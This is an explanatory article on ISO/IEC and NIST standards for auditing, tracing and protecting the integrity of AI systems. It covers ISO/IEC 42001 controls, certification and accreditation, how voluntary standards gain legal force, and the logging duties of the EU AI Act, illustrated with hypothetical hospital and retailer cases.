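# ISO and NIST standards for the auditability, traceability and integrity of AI systems

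## What the three properties mean and how standards come to bind

Standards for the auditability, traceability and integrity of AI systems set out what records organisations should keep about their AI, how to trace a result back to its causes, and how to protect data, models and logs from improper change. The main publishers are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. ISO issues its AI standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission, so their names begin with ISO/IEC. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing further standards to support the EU's 2024 AI Act.

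The central ISO document is ISO/IEC 42001, which sets out a management system for AI: the policies, roles, processes and records an organisation uses to pursue set objectives. EN 18286 serves a similar purpose for companies that must comply with the AI Act. ISO/IEC 24970 and the European draft prEN 18229-1 cover event logs, the time-stamped records of what a system or its operators did. The relevant NIST documents are the AI Risk Management Framework and Special Publication (SP) 800-53, a long list of security measures. ISO/IEC 27001 covers information security, and ISO/IEC 42006 applies to firms that certify others. The vocabulary of traceability and auditing comes from two older documents that are not specific to AI, ISO 9000 and ISO 19011.

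ISO sells its standards, and the free previews usually stop after the first few pages. ISO/IEC 42001 is easier to consult than most because India adopted it as a national standard, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) contains the identical text.

### Traceability

ISO's general definition of traceability is in ISO 9000. The 2015 wording, quoted by the Serbian standards institute ISS under *traceability*, is the "ability to trace the history, application or location of an object". For products and services, the notes mention the origin of materials and parts, the processing history, and where the product or service went after delivery. These categories suit physical goods. For an AI system, the materials are the training data and any model bought from outside, the processing history covers training runs, tests and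 updates, and the location after delivery means which customers are running which version. An investigator usually starts from a single output and works back through the inputs, the model version, the data and the people who made the decisions. Provenance, the documented origin and history of data, a model or a piece of content, supplies part of that trail.

Because traceability is an ability, an organisation can lose it without deleting anything. It is enough that two records exist and nothing links them.

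ISO published a new edition of ISO 9000 in May 2026, and the foreword to *Quality management* (2026) lists modified definitions among the changes. Traceability is still a defined term, and the French edition (ISO, 2026) names it, along with effectiveness and efficiency, as something that quality requirements can concern. ISO 9000 does not itself require traceability, so any duty to trace has to come from a customer, a law or another standard.

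Laboratory scientists also use "traceability" for the chain of calibrations that links a measurement to a reference. The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), in its entry on *object traceability*, recommends using that full term wherever a reader might confuse the two meanings.

### Integrity

Title 44 of the US Code defines integrity as "guarding against improper information modification or destruction" and adds that it includes non-repudiation and authenticity. This definition appears in OpenJurist's *44 U.S.C. § 3542*, a section that Congress later replaced with section 3552. Non-repudiation means that whoever wrote or approved a record cannot credibly deny it later. Authenticity means that the record comes from where it appears to come from. The statute and NIST both list integrity, confidentiality and availability as the three aims of information security.

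ISO/IEC 42001 treats integrity a little differently. It defines information security as the preservation of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and a note lists authenticity, accountability and non-repudiation as further properties that may be included. An unsigned log that nobody has altered could therefore meet ISO's definition of integrity but not the American one, because nothing proves who wrote it.

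NIST's publications also define integrity differently from one another. The NIST glossary lists some two dozen wordings. Under SP 800-57, a guideline on managing cryptographic keys, data keep their integrity as long as nobody has altered them without authority. Under SP 800-175A, data lose their integrity only if a change is both unauthorised and undetected. SP 800-175B contains both versions. SP 800-160 uses "complete and unaltered", with no exception for authorised changes. SP 800-113 defines integrity as the ability to detect even minute changes, which is a property of the safeguard rather than the data.

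These differences matter when, for example, an intruder edits a log and a checksum exposes the edit the next morning. The log has lost its integrity if integrity means freedom from unauthorised change, but not if only undetected changes count. Common safeguards for logs, such as chained checksums, reveal tampering without preventing it, so an organisation that promises "log integrity" should specify which meaning it intends. NIST warns readers on the front page of its *Glossary* not to treat the entries as "official" or "preferred" definitions, except those that come straight from law. The statutory wording falls under that exception, which is a fair reason to start from it.

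In debates about misinformation, "information integrity" means the reliability of content in public circulation. This is different from keeping a file unaltered, since a perfectly preserved file can be full of falsehoods.

### Auditability

Auditability is the degree to which an independent person can check claims about a system against evidence. This definition is not ISO's. Clause 3 of ISO/IEC 42001 defines 26 terms, in addition to those it adopts from ISO's general AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989. The 26 include "audit", "documented information" and "statement of applicability", but not "auditability" or "traceability", although "traceability" appears in the guidance on event logs. Standards Australia writes in *Spotlight on* (2025) that the requirements for internal audit and management review "support auditability", which is about as close as the official commentary comes to a definition.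 ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to keep and protect certain records, which make a system auditable if they are good enough.

A standards body could define "auditability". The OPC Foundation, which specifies how industrial machines exchange data, includes it among the defined terms of its *OPC Unified Architecture*.

ISO does define an audit. The January 2025 draft of the current ISO 19011, *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2025), describes it as a "systematic, independent and documented process" of obtaining objective evidence and judging how far it meets the audit criteria, which are the requirements the auditor compares it against. The evidence can be records, statements of fact or other information, provided it is relevant and verifiable. The comparison yields findings of conformity or nonconformity. The EU Agency for Railways (ERA), under *Audit*, also gives ISO's note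 that auditors must not be responsible for the object they audit. ISO/IEC 42001 has a slightly shorter definition that omits "documented", but this makes little difference because organisations must keep evidence of their audits anyway.

An auditor who has criteria and no verifiable evidence is left with the organisation's word. Even with good evidence the result has limits, because ISO expects auditors to work from samples, time and money being finite. A clean finding concerns the records that the auditor happened to draw, and its weight depends on how well the auditor chose them. (The same draft lists "integrity" first among the principles of auditing. There it means the honesty, competence and impartiality of the auditor.)

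### One unrecorded update

Suppose a hospital uses a model to sort chest X-rays by urgency. A log that nobody can edit records the time, image number and urgency score for every result, but not the model version. An engineer then replaces the model with a newer version without telling anyone.

The log's integrity is intact, but traceability is lost. When a patient with a collapsed lung waits nine hours, the hospital can find the score but not which model produced it. The hospital is therefore only partly auditable, because an auditor can confirm that the system gave that score at that minute but not that it was the system the hospital had tested. Whether the model itself kept its integrity depends on whether the engineer had authority to change it, which the missing record would have shown.

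Records can also be traceable but lack integrity. Suppose the hospital keeps a spreadsheet of every model version, the date it went live and the person who approved it, and the whole team can edit the file. The spreadsheet would appear to show which version was running that night, but an auditor would have no way to tell whether someone had filled in that row a week later.

Accountability depends on recording who made a change as well as which version was in use. The *Glossary of Terms* from NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, quotes a 2023 joint EU-US vocabulary that ties accountability in a system to actions that can be traced uniquely to an entity. If four engineers share a login, even a complete version history will not show which of them made each change.

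### Requirements, guidance, frameworks and catalogues

In ISO standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. ISO/IEC 42001 is a requirements standard because its main clauses use "shall", so an auditor can decide for each clause whether the organisation has complied. ISO 19011 is guidance, so it contains no requirements that an organisation could fail to meet.

The same document can use both "shall" and "should". Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 lists controls, which are measures an organisation adopts to treat a risk. Under one of them, the organisation "shall" define and document a process for recording where its data came from. Annex B repeats the control with "should" and adds advice on carrying it out. Even the "shall" in Annex A is conditional, because organisations need not use every control. Each organisation chooses the controls its risks call for, lists them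 in a Statement of Applicability, and justifies there why it left out the others. An auditor can then hold the organisation to the controls it has listed as adopted.

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) describes itself as voluntary and suitable for organisations of any size in any sector, and says organisations may put it into practice "in varying degrees". It groups the work under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A consultant can assess a company against the framework, but it sets no pass mark, so the consultant has to choose one.

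SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls from which an organisation selects. Although the controls are worded as instructions, each applies only once the organisation selects it or a rule requires it. NIST also prepares overlays, which select and adapt controls for a particular kind of system. An assessor can test whether a chosen control works, but there is no certificate for the catalogue as a whole.

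Certification is a third party's written statement that an organisation or product meets a standard, so the standard must contain requirements. ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 27001 both do. A standard does not itself create a certification scheme, and Standards Australia notes that certification arrangements are outside the scope of ISO/IEC 42001. Buyers should read a certificate for either standard closely, because it covers the organisation's management system and not any particular model. The organisation sets the boundaries of that system, which may include only one part of a larger company.

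### Who checks whom

An organisation that follows ISO/IEC 42001 must first audit itself at planned intervals, choosing auditors so that the process is objective and impartial. It may hire an outsider, but the audit still counts as internal, or "first-party", because the outsider works on the organisation's behalf. Under the 2025 draft of ISO 19011, internal auditors should be independent of the activity they audit where practicable, though ISO acknowledges that small organisations may not be able to achieve this fully.

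Customers can audit their suppliers, which ISO calls a second-party audit. A hospital that buys its X-ray model has good reason to examine the vendor closely, but it will see only what the contract allows.

Outside bodies carry out third-party audits, a category that includes certification, accreditation and regulatory audits, according to the current edition of ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (ISO 19011:2026). A certification body examines the management system, records each unmet requirement as a nonconformity, usually graded major or minor, and decides whether to issue a certificate. ISO does not issue certificates itself. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the rules for these audits, ISO 19011 supplements it, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds rules for AI. According to iTeh Standards, which sells standards, ISO/IEC 42006 covers matters such as the choice of audit team, the length of audits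 and the withdrawal of certificates.

The company under audit normally chooses and pays its certification body, so the certification body also needs to be checked. Accreditation is the official check that it is competent and impartial. In Britain, the national accreditation body, UKAS, does this. An accreditation body reviews how the certifier works and may sit in on an audit, but it does not re-examine every client. Unaccredited bodies also sell certificates, and a buyer who relies on one can judge it only by the certifier's reputation.

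Regulators enforce the law whether or not an organization holds a certificate. In ISO's vocabulary, when the audit criteria are legal requirements, an auditor reports "compliance" or "non-compliance" instead of conformity or nonconformity. A regulator may accept a certificate as evidence, but can give it little weight unless a law provides otherwise.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

A standard does not by itself create a legal duty or give legal protection. The British edition of ISO 9000, BSI's *Quality management* (2026), carries the notice "Compliance with a British Standard cannot confer immunity from legal obligations." India and Australia have both adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard, but adoption alone does not oblige companies there to follow it. A standard becomes binding by one of five routes.

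The simplest way to make a standard binding is by contract. A buyer writes into the agreement that the supplier must hold a certificate, keep logs for a set period or admit the buyer's auditors. If the supplier doesn't, it has broken the contract, and the buyer has the usual remedies. The contract binds only the parties, so the vendor's poor records alone give the patient who waited nine hours no claim under the hospital's agreement.

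A law can also cite a standard. Sometimes it orders a public agency to use a named document. The EU uses harmonised standards, which are European standards made at the European Commission's request to support EU law. Once the Commission has cited such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a product that meets it has a presumption of conformity, which means it counts as meeting the legal duties that the standard covers. According to the Commission, this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, who have to show that the product does not conform. The standard remains voluntary, and a provider (the party that places an AI system on the market) may prove by other means that it meets the law.

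The European Commission first sends a request that specifies which legal requirements a standard should cover. For the AI Act it named ten areas, including record-keeping through logs, data quality and cybersecurity. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, set up in 2021, then drafts the standard. After publication, the Commission reviews the text against the law and cites it only if the review is favourable. Being well known is not enough for an international standard to qualify. The Commission found that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system that the AI Act requires, and asked for a new standard. That standard, EN 18286, was cited in October 2026. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give a company a presumption of conformity.

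A legislature can create a safe harbour, which limits the liability of companies that follow a named standard by giving them a defence in court or a lower penalty. Companies remain free not to follow the standard and lose only this protection if they don't. A company that invokes a safe harbour will normally have to prove from its own records that it followed the standard, so it can lose the protection if they have a gap like the hospital's missing version number.

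Supervision is less formal. A banking supervisor, for example, can ask a bank why its model records fall short of a recognised standard even if no law names that standard. The bank may answer that its own method is better, but it then has to persuade supervisors who will return the next year. A standard can therefore shape practice across an industry without being enacted in law.

The last route is the law against deceptive claims. A company does not have to adopt the NIST framework, but if it advertises that it has, the claim must be true, and a consumer protection authority can check it against the company's records. This works much better for a claim like "certified to ISO/IEC 42001", which is either true or false, than for "aligned with the NIST framework", which is very hard to disprove because each organisation decides how much of the framework to carry out.

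### The documents and their status

As of December 2026 the main documents stand as follows.

| Document | Type | Addressee | Certifiable? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Requirements for an AI management system | Any organisation that provides or uses AI | Yes | Published 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1 | Technical standards on logging | Makers of AI systems | Not as a management system | prEN 18229-1 is a draft |
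| EN 18286 | Requirements for a quality management system | Providers under the EU AI Act | In principle | Cited in the Official Journal, October 2026 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary framework | Any organisation | No | Version 1.0 (2023), under revision |
| NIST SP 800-53 | Control catalogue | US federal agencies; others by choice | No | Revision 5 |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Requirements for an information security management system | Any organisation | Yes | Published, 2022 edition |
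| ISO/IEC 42006 | Requirements for certifiers | Certification bodies | No; used in accreditation | Published 2025 |
| ISO 19011 | Guidance on auditing | Auditors and audit managers | No | Fourth edition, May 2026 |
| ISO 9000 | Concepts and vocabulary | Users of quality standards | No | Fifth edition, May 2026 |

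## ISO/IEC 42001: the certifiable AI management system

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to any organisation that provides or uses products or services with AI in them, and its definition of an organisation runs from a sole trader to a public authority. Clauses 4 to 10 hold the requirements for the management system itself, and Annex A adds 38 controls from which the organisation selects. (*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), a comparison of ISO, NIST and EU rules, sorts the 38 under nine control objectives, while the Japanese accreditation body ISMS-AC (2026) counts ten. Both can be right, because the group on the AI life cycle has two halves, each with its own objective.)

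ISO/IEC 42001 takes its clause numbers and much of its wording from a template that ISO uses for all its management system standards, including ISO 9001 on quality and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security. The template requires an organisation to determine whether climate change is a relevant issue for it, so this requirement also applies to organisations seeking an AI certificate. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for applications built on language models, describes ISO/IEC 42001 as a sibling of ISO/IEC 27001 under this template. A company that holds an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate will already have document control, internal audits and management reviews, and can extend them to AI.

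### From scope to corrective action

Suppose the hospital with the unrecorded model update wants a certificate. It first works out its role. Because it uses AI that someone else built, it is an "AI customer" in ISO's terms. Under a note to clause 4.1, that role can determine which requirements and controls apply and to what extent. The hospital then defines and documents the scope of its management system, which could include radiology and leave out the chatbot that books appointments. In that case, the requirements would apply only to radiology, and "top management" would mean the people who run the part of the hospital within the scope, according to the definitions in the official preview, iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2023).

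Those managers adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The hospital also sets risk criteria, which separate the risks it will accept from those it won't.

Next, staff assess the risks by identifying what could help or hinder the hospital in reaching its AI objectives. They estimate the consequences for the hospital, individuals and society, add a realistic likelihood where they can, and compare the result with the criteria. ISO prescribes no scale or formula, but requires a process designed to give "consistent, valid and comparable results" when staff repeat it, so a risk that scores high in March and low in April needs an explanation.

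In risk treatment, the hospital decides what to do about each risk and which controls it needs to do so. It then compares these controls with Annex A to check that it has not overlooked any necessary ones. It may also design its own controls or take them from other sources. It records its choices in the Statement of Applicability, with a reason for including or excluding each control. The designated managers approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risk.

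A separate AI system impact assessment covers how the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies. The hospital has to consider the findings in its risk assessment, which might otherwise focus on lawsuits and downtime. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* treats this assessment as mandatory for systems with high potential impact. Clause 6.1.4 sets no such threshold, although the guidance in Annex B lets the organisation define which circumstances call for an assessment.

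Clause 8 covers operation. The hospital applies its controls, repeats the risk and impact assessments at planned intervals and when something significant changes, and keeps planned changes under control. It must also review the consequences of unintended changes. The engineer's unannounced replacement of the model falls under this clause.

Clause 9 covers monitoring, internal audit and management review. In the review, managers examine audit results and trends in nonconformities and decide what to change. Under clause 10, staff who find a nonconformity must correct it, deal with its consequences, look for the cause and check whether it has happened elsewhere. If an engineer replaced a model without recording the new version number, adding the number to the log would be a correction, and fixing whatever allowed the unrecorded change would be corrective action.

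### Records, monitoring and internal audit

Clause 7.5 covers "documented information", ISO's term for both the documents that set out how to do something and the records that prove somebody did it. These can be in any medium. As the full text in the Indian edition shows, the organisation must keep the records required by the standard, plus any others it judges necessary for the management system to work. Each needs suitable identification, such as a date, an author or a reference number. The organisation must also control changes to its records, protect them adequately against dangers such as loss of integrity (clause 7.5.3), and decide how long to keep them and how to dispose of them.

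The clause requires records to be "adequately" protected, but it doesn't require checksums, digital signatures or storage that can't be overwritten, and it doesn't set a retention period. An auditor could still record a nonconformity against the hospital's spreadsheet of model versions, because anyone on the team can change an old row unnoticed. The hospital could respond by restricting who may edit the file and turning on change history. It would need to buy something more elaborate only if its own risk assessment called for it.

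Retention periods are harder to challenge. Suppose the hospital deletes its event logs after thirty days, as its written policy requires. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* notes that certificates typically run for three years, with a surveillance audit each year. At each audit, the auditor would find only the last month of logs. Because the hospital followed its policy, the auditor's best argument is probably clause 8.1, which requires enough records to give confidence that processes ran as planned. The auditor would have to identify something the hospital can no longer establish, such as whether the model was running in the spring.

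Clause 9.1 requires the organisation to decide what to measure, how and when, to keep evidence of the results, and to evaluate whether the management system is effective. The organisation chooses its own measures, so a hospital could track only how quickly its triage model returns a score and not know how often the model is wrong. If accurate triage is one of the hospital's stated AI objectives, an auditor can object that the monitoring doesn't show whether the hospital is meeting it. Otherwise, the auditor has to go back to the risk assessment and ask why the hospital did not set that objective.

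Each internal audit needs defined criteria and scope, and the results must reach the relevant managers. The organisation sets the frequency and methods, taking into account how important each process is and what earlier audits found. It must keep evidence of the audit programme and its results, so an outside auditor can check what the internal audits found.

According to Standards Australia, the documents an organisation would typically maintain include the policy and scope, the risk assessment and treatment plan with the Statement of Applicability, impact assessments, competence records, monitoring results and event logs, internal audit reports, and the output of management reviews. Most of these document how the organisation runs the management system. Event logs are the main item that can show what an AI system did in a particular case.

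### Technical documentation, logs, provenance and suppliers

Four controls in Annex A matter most for tracing a result. The middle column of the table applies to a control only once the organisation has adopted it.

| Control | What ISO fixes | What the organisation decides |
|---|---|---|
| A.6.2.7 Technical documentation | Determine what users, partners, supervisory authorities and other groups need, and provide it | Contents, level of detail and form |
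| A.6.2.8 Event logs | Keep logs at least while the system is in use | Whether to log during development and testing, which events to log, how long to keep the logs |
| A.7.5 Data provenance | Define and document a process for recording provenance over the life of the data and the system | What to record and whether to verify it |
| A.10.3 Suppliers | Have a process that keeps purchased services, products and materials in line with the organisation's approach to responsible AI | Which suppliers to examine, how closely, and what to demand of them |

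The control on logs is the most definite of the four. As worded in Aviso Consultancy's *AI system recording of event logs*, the organisation chooses the phases in which to log, "but at the minimum when the AI system is in use". *A.6.2.8*, from the compliance software firm Cyberday, describes the same minimum. Aviso also uses "shall" in its next sentence, on automatic logging. In the standard, that sentence is in Annex B and uses "should", so a reader who relied on Aviso would mistake advice for a requirement.

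Annex B suggests logging the time of each use, the data the system worked on and any outputs outside the intended range. It advises keeping logs for as long as the system's intended use requires, within the organisation's retention policy. ISO/IEC 24970 and the European draft prEN 18229-1 give far more detail about what a log should contain.

The hospital's log meets A.6.2.8 because logging ran whenever the model was in use. The log omits the model version, but the control does not require it and Annex B does not list it among its examples. An auditor could raise this omission only as a failure of change control under clause 8.1.

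Annex B's guidance on provenance mentions the creation, updating, validation and transfer of data. According to Standards Australia, the guidance also encourages organisations to document sources, labelling, transformations and known biases. The control itself requires a process for recording provenance, so an auditor tests whether that process exists and whether people follow it. A company could enter "origin unknown" for a dataset it bought ten years ago and still conform, if its process allows that entry.

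The hospital did not train its model, so the vendor holds most of the provenance records. Annex B advises organisations to ensure that suppliers deliver adequate documentation and to require corrective action when a component does not perform as intended. This gives the hospital a reason to request the training records, but only a contract can give it a right to receive them. Control A.10.2 requires the organisation to allocate responsibilities among itself, its suppliers, its customers and other parties, so an auditor can ask who was responsible for recording the model version after each update.

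These controls do not require anyone to link the log to the vendor's file on the training data or to the manual that describes the model.

### Leaving a control out

An organisation can exclude any Annex A control through its Statement of Applicability, for all its AI systems or only for some. Under Clause 6.1.3, the justification can include that the risk assessment does not show the control to be necessary and that laws or other external requirements do not call for it.

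A furniture retailer might use a language model to draft product descriptions, which an employee reads before they go online. The retailer leaves out A.6.2.8 on the grounds that a bad description would do little harm, the employee would catch most errors and no law requires logs. An auditor would probably accept this. A year later, the retailer adds a chatbot that can grant or refuse refunds, but nobody revises the Statement. The old reasons do not fit the chatbot, because it makes decisions about customers' money without an employee reviewing them.

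The auditor could object to the exclusion on several grounds. Under ISO/IEC 42006, as quoted in the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026) from NABCB, India's accreditation board for certifiers, one aim of the audit is to ensure that the client has identified the necessary controls from its risk assessment. If the retailer's assessment rates wrongful refusals as serious and proposes logging as the remedy, the exclusion contradicts it. The certification body also has to check that the assessment covers the activities inside the scope, which it does not if it never mentions the chatbot. An assessment that considers only the consequences for the retailer omits those for individuals, which clause 6.1.2 requires it to consider. The exclusion would also not be justified if a law or contract required logs. The audit firm BARR Advisory likewise expects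 auditors to verify that organisations have good reasons for omitting controls, in the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Requirements Explained* (2025).

It is not enough for the auditor to say that the retailer tolerates too much risk, because the risk criteria belong to the retailer. If its managers have decided that fifty wrongful refusals a month are acceptable, the auditor can ask whether they approved that figure and whether anybody counts the refusals. (Counting them would be difficult without a log.)

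Customers usually see none of this. The certificate must identify the version of the Statement of Applicability it is based on, as NABCB quotes the rule, but it does not have to list the controls. The organisation only has to make its controls available to interested parties "as appropriate". A buyer who cares about logs therefore has to ask for the Statement and look for A.6.2.8 and the reason given for including or excluding it.

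### One standard for all sizes and uses

The introduction to ISO/IEC 42001 states that the document "avoids specific guidance on management processes" and leaves organisations to combine existing frameworks, other standards and their own experience. The stated reasons are that AI has many different uses, organisations differ in size and structure, and governance needs to be balanced against innovation.

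This flexibility makes sense. Requiring every organisation to keep logs for ten years would be absurd for a furniture retailer and possibly inadequate for a company whose software controls a pacemaker. A system that keeps learning in use needs different records from one that stays fixed between releases. If ISO had written its requirements for the largest developers, most organisations that use AI would be unable to get certified.

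Critics mostly object that the standard does not assess the AI system itself. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes a method for scoring AI risks, finds strengths in ISO/IEC 42001's approach to institutional governance but no technical classification of AI failures and no way to score a system's exposure. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), on AI that controls physical machinery, points out that the standard assigns no security levels to a system's components. It proposes adding a separate diagnosis of the system without changing the auditor's finding on conformity, and tries this out on an incident involving a Cruise robotaxi. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) contrasts the standard with a long, questionnaire-like catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer that takes an assessor through a single AI application step by step. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic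 AI* (2026), a certificate does not attest that any particular system is "safe, lawful or fair".

Much of this criticism only points out that ISO/IEC 42001 is a management standard, not a product standard, and ISO never claimed otherwise. A better objection is that it sets no minimum contents for records. Controls have to vary with the risk, but a few minimum contents could be the same for everyone. Requiring every log to identify the model version would add almost no work for the retailer. Without such a rule, two companies can hold the same certificate while only one of them can reconstruct a decision for a customer who complains.

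### The companion documents

ISO has published further documents that supply some of the missing method. An organisation can obtain an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without following them.

ISO/IEC 23894, from 2023, gives guidance on managing AI risks and builds on ISO 31000, ISO's general guide to risk management. Notes in clause 6 of ISO/IEC 42001 refer to it for deciding how much risk to accept and for carrying out the whole risk management process. Because it is guidance, an auditor cannot record a nonconformity against it directly. But if an organisation writes the method into its own procedures and then doesn't follow it, an auditor can record a nonconformity, because the second stage of a certification audit tests whether the organisation follows its own procedures.

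ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, expands on the impact assessment. It covers when to carry one out, whom to involve, and what to record about the system, its data and the people it may affect. An investigator would value a completed assessment mainly for its date. A hospital can show what it expected to go wrong with its X-ray model only if it wrote the assessment before putting the model into use, rather than after the nine-hour wait.

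The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality for machine learning. ISO/IEC 42001 takes its definition of data quality from part 1, under which data have quality if they meet the organisation's own requirements for a specific context. A set of adult chest X-rays could therefore be good data for a general hospital and poor data for a children's hospital. Part 3 sets out how to manage data quality. ISO/IEC 42006 requires an audit team to have collective knowledge of the relevant documents from a list that includes part 3, ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42005. All three therefore have some influence on audits, although the audit criteria come from ISO/IEC 42001.

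### How many certificates, and for what

No reliable worldwide count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates exists. ISO's yearly survey for 2024, which GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) summarises, covers sixteen standards but not ISO/IEC 42001. For comparison, the survey counted 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001.

The survey figures come from IAF CertSearch, a database of certificates that the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) created with its members. The IAF requires certification bodies to use it, and Johnston (2025), in *IAF Mandatory Document 28 Drives Upload of Over 2.5 Million Certifications*, credits that rule with filling the database. But the German accreditation body, DAkkS, does not enforce the rule, and warned certifiers in *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database* that even voluntary uploads may be inadmissible under accreditation law. A future count from this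 source could therefore miss a large share of German certificates.

The remaining evidence is indirect. The consulting firm BCG (2026) announced in January 2026 that it was among the first 100 organisations in the world to obtain the certificate. The claim is hard to check without a full register, and it doesn't show how many organisations have obtained it since. *LAAF* calls the evidence on adoption thin and attributes this to the late start of accredited certification, in 2024 and 2025.

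Some countries have only just begun accrediting certification bodies for ISO/IEC 42001. *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025) reports that the Standards Council of Canada had accredited its first, MHM Advisory, by September 2025. Japan adopted the text as a national standard in August 2025, and ISMS-AC accredited the first two certification bodies there in January 2026. A slow start may not predict low uptake, since ISMS-AC's chart for information security rises from 144 certified organisations in Japan to 8,470 over more than twenty years.

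The scope statements are more informative than the totals. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, announced its certificate in November 2024. It covered Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe, and a surveillance audit a year later produced no findings. These results are useful to customers of those four services, but customers of any other AWS service would first have to check whether AWS has since widened the scope to include it.

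The certificate that the Danish company Auditdata (2026) has put online contains a full example of such a statement. It covers the use of AI to support software development, operation and product improvement, and in consulting services and internal processes. The certificate refers to version 02 of the Statement of Applicability, dated 12 March 2026, and states that it does not authorise product labelling. The wording concerns the use of AI in the company's work, but it is unclear whether it also covers any AI features in the products, and a hospital or clinic buying them would want to ask.

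Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, obtained its certificate in January 2025 from Schellman, a certification body with US accreditation. Anthropic (2025) described it as independent validation of its framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks. The announcement does not state the scope and refers readers to the company's Trust Center for the certificate. An Anthropic help page lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the credentials for its commercial products and directs consumer users to a separate page. Only the scope statement could settle whether the certificate also covers the consumer versions. The Cloud Security Alliance's public *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) shows neither the scope nor the Statement of Applicability.

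Both AWS and Anthropic obtained their certificates before July 2025, when ISO published its rules for AI certification auditors, ISO/IEC 42006.

Companies sometimes claim more than a certificate can support. In *IAS Achieves ISO 42001:2023 Recertification for AI Management System*, the advertising measurement company Integral Ad Science reported that it had extended the certification's scope to two more products, and said the certification shows customers that its use of AI is "safe, responsible and transparent".

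In Europe, CEN approved the standard on 13 March 2026 as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026. According to the foreword in iTeh Standards' *Information technology*, the national standards bodies of 34 countries, including the United Kingdom and Türkiye, must adopt it by September 2026 and withdraw any conflicting national standards. CEN and CENELEC took over ISO's text unchanged, so the mismatch with the AI Act remains. The standard is now European but not harmonised, so a certificate still gives no presumption of conformity.

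## ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1: what an AI system must log

ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the contents of event logs almost entirely to the organisation. ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1, both still drafts in December 2026, cover the AI system itself rather than how it is managed. The European draft is intended to support one article of the EU AI Act.

### The logging duty in the AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. High-risk systems include those that score loan applicants or screen job candidates, and many medical devices that use AI. The duty falls on the provider because it concerns the system's design. Recording must be automatic, so a provider cannot comply by asking hospital staff to write down each result.

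The logs must make it possible to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment and that affects legal compliance or alters the intended purpose. They must also help the provider monitor the system after sale and let deployers monitor it in use.

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the July 2026 amendment did not change the wording of Article 12. The amendment did postpone the logging duty to December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others, according to the dates printed with the European Union's *Article 12*.

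The Act specifies log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare passers-by with a watchlist. These systems must at least record when each use starts and ends, which reference database they searched, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the result. (Article 14(5) normally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, except where the law considers this disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum.) The minimum does not include faces that produced no match. This keeps thousands of passers-by out of the log, but an auditor then cannot use the log to work out how often the system missed someone on the watchlist.

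Article 12 requires systems to be able to record logs, and other articles require providers and deployers to keep them. Under the European Union's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs* (2024), providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. If a hospital's X-ray model counts as high-risk, and the hospital's policy is to delete its logs after thirty days, it might therefore pass an ISO/IEC 42001 audit and still break Article 26(6) once that article applies.

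Both duties depend on who controls the logs. If the X-ray model runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor probably holds the log and the hospital may have nothing to keep. If it runs on the hospital's own machines, the vendor may never see the log, although it needs the information to monitor its product. Article 13 partly addresses this by requiring the instructions for use to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs.

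### Designing the logging system

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) is the draft of ISO/IEC 24970 that went out for voting in November 2025, and some of its wording may have changed since. It defines auditability as the "capability of collecting and making available necessary evidential information" for an audit. ISO took the definition from its cloud computing vocabulary and replaced "cloud service" with "AI system". The definition covers the supply of evidence, but an auditor can only answer a question with that evidence if the log contains the relevant events.

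Clause 6 requires an organisation to consider risk when it decides which events to detect, which of them are relevant, and which relevant ones to log. For example, an X-ray vendor could have its software detect every blurred image, treat as relevant only those blurred enough to affect the score, and log only the ones that nobody retook. Investigators cannot later recover the information excluded at each step.

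Some of the logging provisions are conditional or only recommended. Logging functions must make it possible to trace connections between events and entries, but only if this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the intended purpose and technically feasible. Entries "should" have a timestamp, and any timestamp "shall" be as accurate and precise as the event and its role require.

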